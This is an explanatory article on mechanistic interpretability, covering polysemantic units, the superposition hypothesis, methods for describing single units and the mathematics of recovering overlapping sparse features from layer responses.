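# Recovering overlapping features from the mixed responses of neural network units

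## Units, features and the problem of mixed responses

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons. For each input, a unit produces one number, called its response or activation. To learn how a network arrives at its output, researchers often start by asking what makes a particular unit respond. Some units respond to one kind of thing, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. Many others respond to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and they are hard to interpret because the same response can have different causes.

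In a much-cited example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Units like this make it harder to trace a computation from layer to layer. If a unit that responds to five features feeds into another unit that responds to five features, the single connection between them combines 25 connections between features that nobody can examine separately.

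The problem of separating such mixtures predates modern networks. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of natural images as sums of a few elements from a large set, an approach called sparse coding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that work as an early form of the problem now studied in neural networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces reports of mixed units in image networks to 2016 and 2017. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" for a network that spreads one feature over units that mainly do something else. Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) into the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units, with some error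 as a result. They demonstrated the effect in very small networks with artificial data, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it has a value for each input. For example, the feature "contains a cat" could be 0 when there is no cat, 1 when a cat is clearly visible, and something in between when a cat is half hidden behind a sofa.

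The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three candidates. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside cat and car. The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemical structure that nobody has understood yet. The paper uses the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

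When a feature is active, it raises or lowers the responses of a layer's units in fixed proportions. That list of proportions, one number per unit, is the feature's direction. If several features are active, their contributions add up:

responses = (value of feature 1 × direction 1) + (value of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

The linear representation hypothesis holds that real networks work this way, at least approximately. It requires only the last step, from a feature's value to the responses, to be a plain sum. Working out that value from the pixels, such as whether a photograph contains a cat, can take any amount of complicated computation. Elhage and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible partly because networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later unit can pick up a linearly stored feature with a single weighted sum.

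Features are sparse if only a few of them are active on any one input. Most photographs contain no cat, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

### Two features in two units

Take an invented layer in which unit 1 responds to cats and cars:

unit 1 = 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car

A response of 0.6 from unit 1 may mean a car at full strength, a cat at 0.75, or a cat at 0.375 with a car at 0.5. The response gives one equation with two unknowns, so it cannot determine the strength of both features, but it still carries information about each. Estimates of a feature are usually scored by R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If cat and car vary independently and with equal variance, the best linear estimate from unit 1 alone scores 0.64 for cat and 0.36 for car.

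Now add a second unit:

unit 2 = 0.6 × cat − 0.8 × car

With two equations, both features have exact solutions:

cat = 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2

car = 0.6 × unit 1 − 0.8 × unit 2

A photograph with only a car at full strength produces the responses (0.6, −0.8), and the formulas return 0 for cat and 1 for car. Unit 1 is still polysemantic, but unit 2's response provides the information needed to separate the two features.

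This case is easy because the two features' directions are at right angles. Cat has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and car has (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which confirms the right angle. If unit 1 and unit 2 are the axes of a plot, the two features form another pair of axes, turned by about 37 degrees (with the car arrow flipped). Rotating the original axes by that angle aligns each with one feature. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a rotation of 45 degrees, which makes every unit polysemantic but loses no information and causes no interference between features. Bereska and Gavves list such a rotation as the trivial explanation of polysemantic units. They also mention two other explanations: noise during training, which can lead a network to spread one feature redundantly over several units, and superposition.

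In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with units. For example, one could scramble the axes of the numbers that represent a word in a language model and undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and the network would behave identically. Other layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This singles out the units' own axes, and Elhage and colleagues argue that it encourages features to align with them, without guaranteeing it. The effect may be strong. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that units of this kind in language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to find feature directions without labels.

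Whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on which features one considers. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a clear case, in which a unit is polysemantic because it combines input features that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Photographs do not come with a list of features, so the judgement is harder. Olah and colleagues saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in images optimised to excite unit 4e:55, and concluded that the unit was not responding to anything that cats and cars share. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, published an essay that disputes this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour,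 and that V-shaped flames excite the unit too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. If Cammarata is right about this unit, it responds to the single feature "pointed", and it seemed mixed only because observers described the images in terms of cats and cars.

### A third feature, and superposition

Let the invented layer also represent dogs, and let dog drive only unit 2.

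| Feature | Effect on unit 1 | Effect on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| car | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| dog | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the responses are (0.8, 0.6). A cat at 1 explains them. So does a car at 1.33 together with a dog at 1.67, since 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.8 and −0.8 × 1.33 + 1.67 = 0.6. Every weighted average of these two explanations also fits. Limiting feature values to 1 would rule out the car and dog on their own, but not a cat at 0.5 with a car at 0.67 and a dog at 0.83. The responses don't determine the feature values, because there are three unknowns and two equations. Only the assumption of sparsity favours the cat alone, because it is the one explanation with a single active feature.

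That assumption is about the photographs, and it can be false. If the picture really showed a car and a dog at those strengths, a sparse method would report a cat instead, with no indication of uncertainty. The assumption also quickly becomes less useful as more features become active. A cat at 1 and a car at 1 produce the responses (1.4, −0.2), and so do a car at 2.33 and a dog at 1.67. Both explanations use two features, so the number of features no longer distinguishes them.

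In two dimensions, the third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Dog overlaps with both cat (their dot product is 0.6) and car (−0.8). Reading "dog" directly off unit 2 therefore gives 0.6 for a photograph that contains only a cat, an error called interference. A car alone gives −0.8, which is less of a problem because a ReLU sets it to zero.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition in a set of features by two conditions. First, each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set. Second, a single decoder, meaning a rule that estimates feature values from the responses, must reach an R² of at least 1 − ε on every feature, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Cat and car fail the first condition, so the two-unit layer is polysemantic without superposition. The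 set of cat, car and dog meets that condition.

They may also meet the second, depending on how often they appear together and on the type of decoder. If at most one feature is ever active, recovery is exact because each direction produces a distinct pattern of responses. As joint appearances become rarer, a decoder that picks the best single-feature explanation approaches a perfect score. A linear decoder, which can only form weighted sums, does not improve in this way. For independent features of equal variance, its best scores are 0.82 for cat, 0.68 for car and 0.50 for dog. A poor score from a linear decoder therefore does not prove that a feature is absent.

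Elhage and colleagues use a simpler criterion, that a layer has more features than dimensions, and the two definitions agree in most cases. When a layer has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, but features can also overlap in a layer with enough dimensions for all of them. The hypothesis about real networks is that they have far more features than dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states this as an ordering, with far fewer active features than units and far fewer units than features.

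*Zoom In* contains what looks like a natural example. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, and that the network can still retrieve "dog" later as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. They inferred this from the network's weights. The example shows one feature sharing units with others, but not how many features the whole layer holds.

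### Averages mix features again

The responses so far were all to a single input. Researchers often use averaged responses instead, such as a unit's mean response over all images of one class. Averaging mixes features in a way that adding more units does not fix.

In the layer with only cat and car, suppose half of the photographs in a set show only a cat at 1 and the other half only a car at 1. The averaged responses are 0.7 for unit 1 and −0.1 for unit 2, and from these the formulas return the correct averages, 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for car. But a set in which every photograph shows a cat at 0.5 beside a car at 0.5 has the same averaged responses. The averages therefore aren't enough to tell the two sets apart, although a single photograph's responses would be.

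Averaging also destroys the sparsity that the three-feature layer depends on. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of photographs with only a cat, only a car and only a dog, each at 1. The averaged responses are about 0.47 and 0.27, and the true average of each feature is a third. One method of recovering the features picks the explanation with the fewest active features, allows no negative values, and breaks ties by the smallest total. Applied to the averaged responses, it gives a cat at 0.53, a car at 0.07 and no dog. Applied to the same photographs one at a time, it makes no mistakes.

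### Readable, identified, used

Claims to have found a feature inside a network can differ considerably in strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, but three are enough for most purposes: the feature is readable, its direction is identified, or the network uses it.

A feature is *readable* if some decoder can estimate its value from the units' responses with a stated accuracy. In the two-feature layer, cat is readable from units 1 and 2 together, and partly readable from unit 1 alone. Testing readability requires inputs with known feature values, and the result applies only to the type of decoder and the collection of inputs used.

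A feature is *identified* if its direction has been worked out from the responses, up to order, sign and scale. These are left open because the responses don't determine which feature to list first, or whether to double a feature's values and halve its direction. A feature can be perfectly readable even if its direction is unknown. If the layer held only car and dog, for example, unit 1 would equal 0.6 × car, and a decoder could recover car exactly by dividing unit 1 by 0.6 and ignoring unit 2. But the direction of car is (0.6, −0.8), which puts more weight on unit 2 than on unit 1, so the decoder's weights would be a poor estimate of it.

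A feature is *used* if changing it inside the network changes what the network does, by the route the claim specifies. Suppose the next layer takes in only one quantity, 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2. Adding any amount of the car direction doesn't change that sum, so car would be readable but have no effect downstream, even if its direction were known exactly. Conversely, a later layer may use a feature whose value no decoder recovers to the chosen accuracy.

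Reducing six levels to three blurs some distinctions, mostly within "used". Finding that the network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces a layer's responses is a weaker result than changing one feature and seeing the predicted effect. The most demanding level in the survey is stricter than both, because the account of the features must predict the effects of changes that nobody used to build it.

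## What the record of a single unit shows and hides

The simplest evidence about a unit is its record, meaning its response to each of many inputs. The record is easy to collect but too long to read, since a test set of photographs can contain 50,000 images. Researchers therefore condense it into an average, a score, a handful of images or a written description. Each of these leaves something out, and can hide the fact that the unit responds to a mixture of features.

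### Class means and selectivity indices

If the photographs have class labels, one can take the unit's mean response to each class, but units that respond differently can have the same mean. Suppose unit A responds at 1 to half of the bird photographs and at 0 to the rest, while unit B responds at 0.5 to all of them. Both have a mean of 0.5 for birds, even though unit A may detect something that only half of the photographs show, such as an open wing, and unit B something that they all show, such as feathers.

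A selectivity index reduces the class means to a single number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

The index is 0 if the unit's average response is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. If units A and B both average 0.1 over the other classes, both score 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The index uses only the class means, so it cannot distinguish units that respond differently but have the same class means.

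A unit's class selectivity score can also hide a mixture of classes. Suppose a unit responds at 1 to every cat and every car, and at 0 to everything else. With ten classes of equal size, its average response outside the top class is 1/9, and it scores 0.8. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that average falls to 1/999 and the score rises to 0.998, although the unit still responds to the same two classes. Conversely, a unit that detects blue backgrounds scores 0 if they are equally common in every class, even though it responds to a single feature. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

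Morcos and colleagues mainly asked whether selective units matter more to the network. They ablated units one at a time, fixing each unit's response at zero for every input, and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so losing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole grid of responses from one detector applied across the image, and they averaged over the grid before averaging over each class.

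These results are a good reason not to treat a clean class average as a sign of importance. They don't show that mixed units matter more than pure ones, because the experiments measured selectivity for classes, not for features. Ablating a single unit is also a weak test, because if other units carry the same information, the damage will be small however useful the unit is. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation may explain why later studies disagreed. One of them, Ukita (2018), found that ablating units strongly selective for edge orientation did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

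Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity helps learning during the first passes through the training data.

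### What the full distribution adds

A histogram of responses to birds distinguishes unit A, which has spikes at 0 and 1, from unit B, which has a single spike at 0.5. Histograms also show how often a unit is active and how its responses to one kind of input compare with its responses to everything else.

That last comparison can change the interpretation of a unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search for units in language models that respond to a two-word phrase, such as "social security", but not to other phrases containing either word. Many units made this distinction almost perfectly, but they also responded to many other inputs, some possibly more strongly than to "social security". The paper's explanation is that the network adds together several units that all respond to the phrase but have different other triggers, so the phrase stands out in the sum.

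Even the complete distribution of a unit's responses does not identify its features. Suppose a unit's response is the sum of two features, cat and car, each present at strength 1 in half of the photographs, independently of the other. The response is 0 for a quarter of the photographs, 1 for half and 2 for the remaining quarter. A unit that counts dogs would produce the same histogram on a set in which a quarter of the photographs show no dogs, half show one and a quarter show two.

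Recording which photograph produced each response helps, because a person can then look at the pictures. But the first unit gives a response of 1 to both cats and cars, so the person has to recognise that they are different things. Features that always occur together pose a further problem. If every bird with an open wing is also photographed against a blue sky, we cannot tell from unit A's record whether the wing or the sky excites it.

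### Strongest-activating inputs

Probably the most common way to interpret a unit is to sort a dataset by the unit's response and look at the top ten or twenty inputs. This reveals a mixture if the features excite the unit about equally. Otherwise, the weaker feature can easily go unseen. In the invented layer described earlier, unit 1 was 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car, so a clear cat gives 0.8 and a clear car gives 0.6. The top twenty inputs are all cats if the dataset contains hundreds of clear cats and no photographs of a cat with a car, but all cars if it contains no cats. Two researchers using these different datasets could therefore give the same unit different names, each supported by twenty good examples.

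Something similar happened in a real network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a unit. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

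Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the sentences that activated a unit most strongly or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The patterns were therefore real within a dataset but did not carry over from one dataset to the next.

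Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute unit 221's apparent polysemanticity to how BERT arranges sentences in its 768-dimensional space. The four datasets occupy separate regions of that space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Random directions, which mix all 768 numbers, produced patterns in 82% of cases, about as often as single units did, so finding a common pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the unit has its own meaning.

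Comparing the response values would have given some warning. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten responses for pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all of the top ten sentences from one dataset excited the unit less than any of the top ten from the other. They also looked for words that become steadily more or less common as a unit's response increases. Roughly a quarter of word-unit pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

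### Synthesised images

Another approach is to construct an input instead of searching for one. Activation maximisation starts with an image of random noise and calculates how changing each pixel's colour would affect the unit's response. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase the response, and repeats. Without some restriction the result is usually unrecognisable, so researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

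preferred image = the image with the highest value of (unit's response − penalty)

Olah and colleagues regard the resulting image as causal evidence because the procedure added everything in it to make the unit respond more. They use images from the dataset to check whether a second kind of input also excites the unit in practice. But with both methods, a person still has to decide what the pictures have in common. Cammarata disputes the original interpretation of the pictures for the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1.

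Olah and colleagues have a stronger case for the curve detectors in an earlier layer of the same network. They drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each detector responded only near its own angle. When they rotated photographs, one detector's response faded as that of the detector for the next angle grew. They list seven kinds of evidence, three of which come from the network's weights rather than from the unit's own record. They say they still cannot fully rule out that a detector also responds to a rare second kind of input.

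A single image optimised to excite a unit tends to hide the mixture of inputs the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, cite earlier work in which different random starting images usually led to the same final image. The optimisation can also blend several kinds of input into one picture, such as a green and a red bell pepper. They instead start from real images. For a unit inside the network, they take the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excite it most and group them by how the network responds to them. They then average the 15 images closest to the centre of each group and start the optimisation from that average.

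For the "grocery store" output unit, this produced separate images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. This variety is unsurprising, because the network was trained to make the unit respond to everything with that label. Nguyen and colleagues also found that units in every hidden layer had several facets, and that units in higher layers had more.

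However, the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance (ten in most of the paper's examples), and the method produces that many images whatever the unit responds to. The images also don't show whether two facets belong to one feature, like red and green peppers, or to unrelated ones, like cats and cars. Because the starting points come from a dataset, the method can miss anything the dataset lacks.

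### Descriptions written by a language model

Large networks have too many units for people to inspect by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues automated the work for OpenAI's older language model GPT-2 XL. One language model reads texts that excite a unit and writes a short description of what the unit responds to. Another model uses the description to predict the unit's responses to new text, and the description is scored by the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Each unit gets only one description, so if a unit responds to several features, its description may cover just the most common trigger or be too vague to be useful.

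Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, instead give each unit five descriptions. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1%, ranked by the unit's mean response over the excerpt.
2. It sorts them by meaning into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and describes what they have in common.

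PRISM scores a unit's polysemanticity by the average similarity between its five descriptions of that unit, and a low similarity suggests a mixed unit. One unit in GPT-2 XL had earlier been labeled "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generated new text that fitted it and compared the unit's responses to that text with its responses to control text. Their main measure, called AUC, is the probability that a fitting text excites the unit more than a control text does, so guessing would score 0.5. They also scored descriptions that should fail, as a check. For units in GPT-2 XL, the results were:

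| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other units at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Written for clusters of random text | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The single descriptions from the 2023 method scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, the figure Kopf and colleagues emphasise. Picking the best of five raises any score, and five descriptions of the wrong units reach 0.65 this way. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is better evidence for PRISM than the 0.85 alone, and suggests that at least one of the five descriptions is usually partly accurate. An average PRISM description is no better than one from the 2023 method. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model from Meta, the best of five scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52, barely above chance.

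PRISM can also misjudge how mixed a unit is, because five clusters cannot separate all the features of a unit that responds to, say, eight unrelated things. It also ranks excerpts by their mean response over 512 tokens (words or parts of words). A unit that responds very strongly to one rare word will have a low mean over the whole excerpt, so PRISM may never select the excerpts that matter most. For the comparison with human judgement, one of the co-authors labelled the clusters for only six units.

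### Shared words

Some units may look mixed only because language is ambiguous. A unit that responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and in another about rivers seems to combine finance with geography, but it may just respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how common this is. They selected 407 words with two clearly different meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then compared a layer's responses to pairs of sentences, at the position of the chosen word. The more alike the two patterns of responses were, the greater the overlap:

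| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | most overlap | second most |
| Different word | third most | least |

Sharing a word therefore produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. This was true in all nine language models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Dividing the gap between those two conditions by the full range from most to least overlap gives a ratio that can be compared across layers. In GPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, this ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the effect of the word itself weakens through the network.

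Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not simply inherited from the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. Their figures support this only for the first layer, and only in some models. In GPT-2 the ratio is 0.71 for the embeddings, 0.74 in the first layer and 0.63 in the second. In BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, the ratio is lower in the first layer than in the embeddings. Most of the figures fit a simpler explanation, that the overlap enters with the embedding and later layers gradually reduce it.

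The study gives two figures for how much apparent polysemanticity this explains. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a unit flagged as polysemantic shared a word. The sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words, and Ait Hou and Hwa caution that this is not a rate for language in general. When they corrected the polysemanticity scores of GPT-2's units, only 10.4% of the flagged units lost the label, on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. They found the same confusion of meanings in the latents of sparse autoencoders.

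A single unit's response also rarely distinguishes the two meanings. In GPT-2, the average responses to the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations in fewer than 1% of units.

### Units as a basis for explanation

Despite these problems, Arora and colleagues found that single units can be a good starting point for explaining what a network does. One of their tests was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B affected the choice. Then they kept the most influential units and replaced the responses of all the others with their averages. About 200 units were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they instead replaced only the responses of those 200 with their averages, the preference almost disappeared.

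The result depends on which values count as units. Arora and colleagues used the values inside each feed-forward layer, where a non-linear function acts on each value separately. When they used the layer's outputs, which are weighted sums of those values, they needed about 100 times as many units. Like those outputs, BERT's sentence representation has no such function acting on its coordinates. The finding that random directions in BERT look as meaningful as single units may therefore not apply to the values inside the feed-forward layers that Arora and colleagues studied.

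They also examined how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After excluding 12 units by hand, they traced 257 influential ones and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The neat grouping is less impressive because of this selection. They then tested the groups by scaling the units' responses up or down, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a single unit from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

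This is good evidence that the network uses these units, and that an explanation in terms of units can be short. It does not show whether each unit has a single meaning. In the two-unit layer with cat and car, the formula for cat needs only two units, both polysemantic. Similarly, 200 units could be enough for choosing a verb while each also responds to unrelated things in other text. The descriptions of the Dallas units suggest this. The "Dallas" group includes a unit that responds mainly to Houston, and one of the units in "say Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'".

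## When overlapping features can be read back: the mathematics

Suppose a researcher knows the direction of every feature in a layer and wants to recover the features' values on one input. This is easier than finding the directions from unlabelled activity, but it can still be impossible. Whether the values can be recovered depends on how many features are active, which ones they are, and what kind of decoder the researcher uses.

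### Signal and interference in a linear readout

Let a layer have m units and d features. Write h for the list of m responses, f for the list of d feature values, and W for the table whose columns are the feature directions. The layer's responses are then

h = Wf

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether this equation holds for real networks. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of its responses to the single objects was close to its response to the combined picture. The match was statistically significant over ten further examples, whereas adding the pictures' pixels gave no such match. This is modest support for the equation, since a layer may have to represent far more than two features at once.

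A linear readout of feature i multiplies each unit's response by a weight and adds up the results. If v_i is the list of weights and w_i the direction of feature i, the readout splits into two parts:

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + sum over all other features j of (v_i · w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. A perfect readout has v_i · w_i = 1 and v_i · w_j = 0 for every other feature j. Every feature has a perfect readout if no feature direction is a linear combination of the others. When there are more features than units, some features have no perfect readout.

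The simplest readout, which Shi and colleagues call a tied readout, uses the feature's own direction as the weights. It often works poorly. In the invented layer with only car and dog, tied readouts mix the features badly, even though unit 1 alone is enough to recover car. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a more extreme example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They start with nearly perpendicular directions and add the same long vector to each, which makes all the feature directions almost identical. Readouts unaffected by the shared vector still recover every feature, as long as only a few are active.

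For independent features of equal variance, the R² scores of linear readouts add up to at most m. This limit follows from a result in the survey by Shi and colleagues that the total squared error is at least (d − m) times the variance of one feature. The best linear scores for cat, car and dog in the two-unit layer were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50, which add up to 2. With 1,000 features in 100 units, the average score cannot exceed 0.1, however sparse the features are. Storing 100 features perfectly and dropping the other 900 also reaches this maximum total of 100. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves the corresponding result for tied readouts of sparse features, that overlapping directions do no better than perpendicular ones when the decoder is linear.

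### Two features in one dimension

A non-linear decoder can escape this limit. Shi and colleagues give an example with a single unit and two features, each either 0 or 1:

h = f1 − f2

The features are independent, and each is active with probability p. The decoder estimates f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h).

| f1 | f2 | h | Estimate of f1 | Estimate of f2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
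| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The only errors come when both features are active and cancel out. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Each feature's variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

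The R² of the best linear estimate of f1 from h is the squared correlation between f1 and h. If each feature has variance s, the covariance of f1 and h is s and the variance of h is 2s. The squared correlation is therefore s² / (s × 2s) = 0.5, whatever the value of p.

The linear decoder does badly because h drops to −1 when f2 is active, which pulls down the estimate of f1 even though f1 is still 0. The ReLU removes this error. It is unnecessary for detecting whether f1 is active, however, because the rule "f1 is active if h exceeds 0.5" gives the same answers as the ReLU decoder. A linear readout can therefore have a mediocre R² and still classify well, which matters when comparing probe scores.

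We can also learn little from an R² of 0.95 about the inputs on which the decoder fails. The decoder misses 5% of the cases in which f1 is active, and these are exactly the cases in which f2 is active too, so anyone looking for that combination would never see it.

With these decoders, sharing the unit still gives a lower average error as long as p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the total squared error for the two features is 0.005, compared with 0.0475 if the unit stored only f1 and the decoder always output the average for f2.

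Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analyze such gains in a larger layer, replacing the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and letting feature values be positive or negative. Perpendicular directions reduce the total squared error by an amount proportional to p × m. With the cube, overlapping directions can reduce it by an amount proportional to p × m³ if there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³. At that sparsity, an average of at most one in m³ features is active per input. When features are more common, the gap between the proof's upper and lower bounds widens, and the exact gain is unknown.

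### Three directions in a plane

With three features in two units, the directions can be spaced 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that the same layer can allow perfect recovery on some inputs and none on others.

Suppose feature values cannot be negative and the decoder applies a ReLU to the tied readouts. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the decoder recovers the feature values exactly for any t.

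If features 1 and 2 are both at 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder identifies the correct features but halves their values. Because the three directions add up to zero, the responses stay the same only when all three features change by the same amount. A better decoder, designed for cases where at least one feature is absent, can therefore recover the correct values by choosing the only set of values that produces the responses and has a minimum of zero.

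If all three features are active at the same strength, their contributions cancel and both units give 0, just as they do when nothing is active. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs. Likewise, the values (3, 2, 1) produce the same responses as (2, 1, 0).

Recovery also requires that feature values not be negative. Otherwise, features 1 and 2, each at 1, would produce the same responses as feature 3 alone at −1, and a decoder that looks for the fewest active features would wrongly return feature 3.

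When features can take any value, two patterns with at most k active features each can differ in up to 2k features. For every such pair to produce different responses, every set of 2k feature directions must be linearly independent. At most m directions can be linearly independent in m dimensions, so if there are at least 2k features, k cannot exceed m/2. With a larger k, some patterns produce the same response, and no decoder can tell them apart.

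Even perfect recovery of the feature values may not show which features belong to the same object. Klindt and colleagues note that if a layer simply adds directions for "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square gives the same responses as a red triangle with a blue square, so a decoder can list the colours and shapes correctly but cannot match each colour to its shape.

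### How much overlap is unavoidable

The total overlap in a layer with more features than dimensions has a lower bound. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions add up to at least

d(d − m) / m

The proof uses the d-by-d table of all dot products between the directions. It also uses the table's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the table stretches space along its main axes.

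1. Every direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries are all 1. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal, which is d.
2. The directions lie in m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. If m numbers add up to d, their squares have the smallest total when each number is d/m, and that total is d²/m.
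4. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, d, leaves d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from two others, with a squared dot product of 0.095 each, and 144 degrees from the other two, with 0.655 each. These add up to 1.5 per direction and 7.5 in total, which equals the bound, so the pentagon has the least overlap possible. The squared dot products for cat, car and dog add up to 2.0, above the minimum of 1.5 for three directions in a plane.

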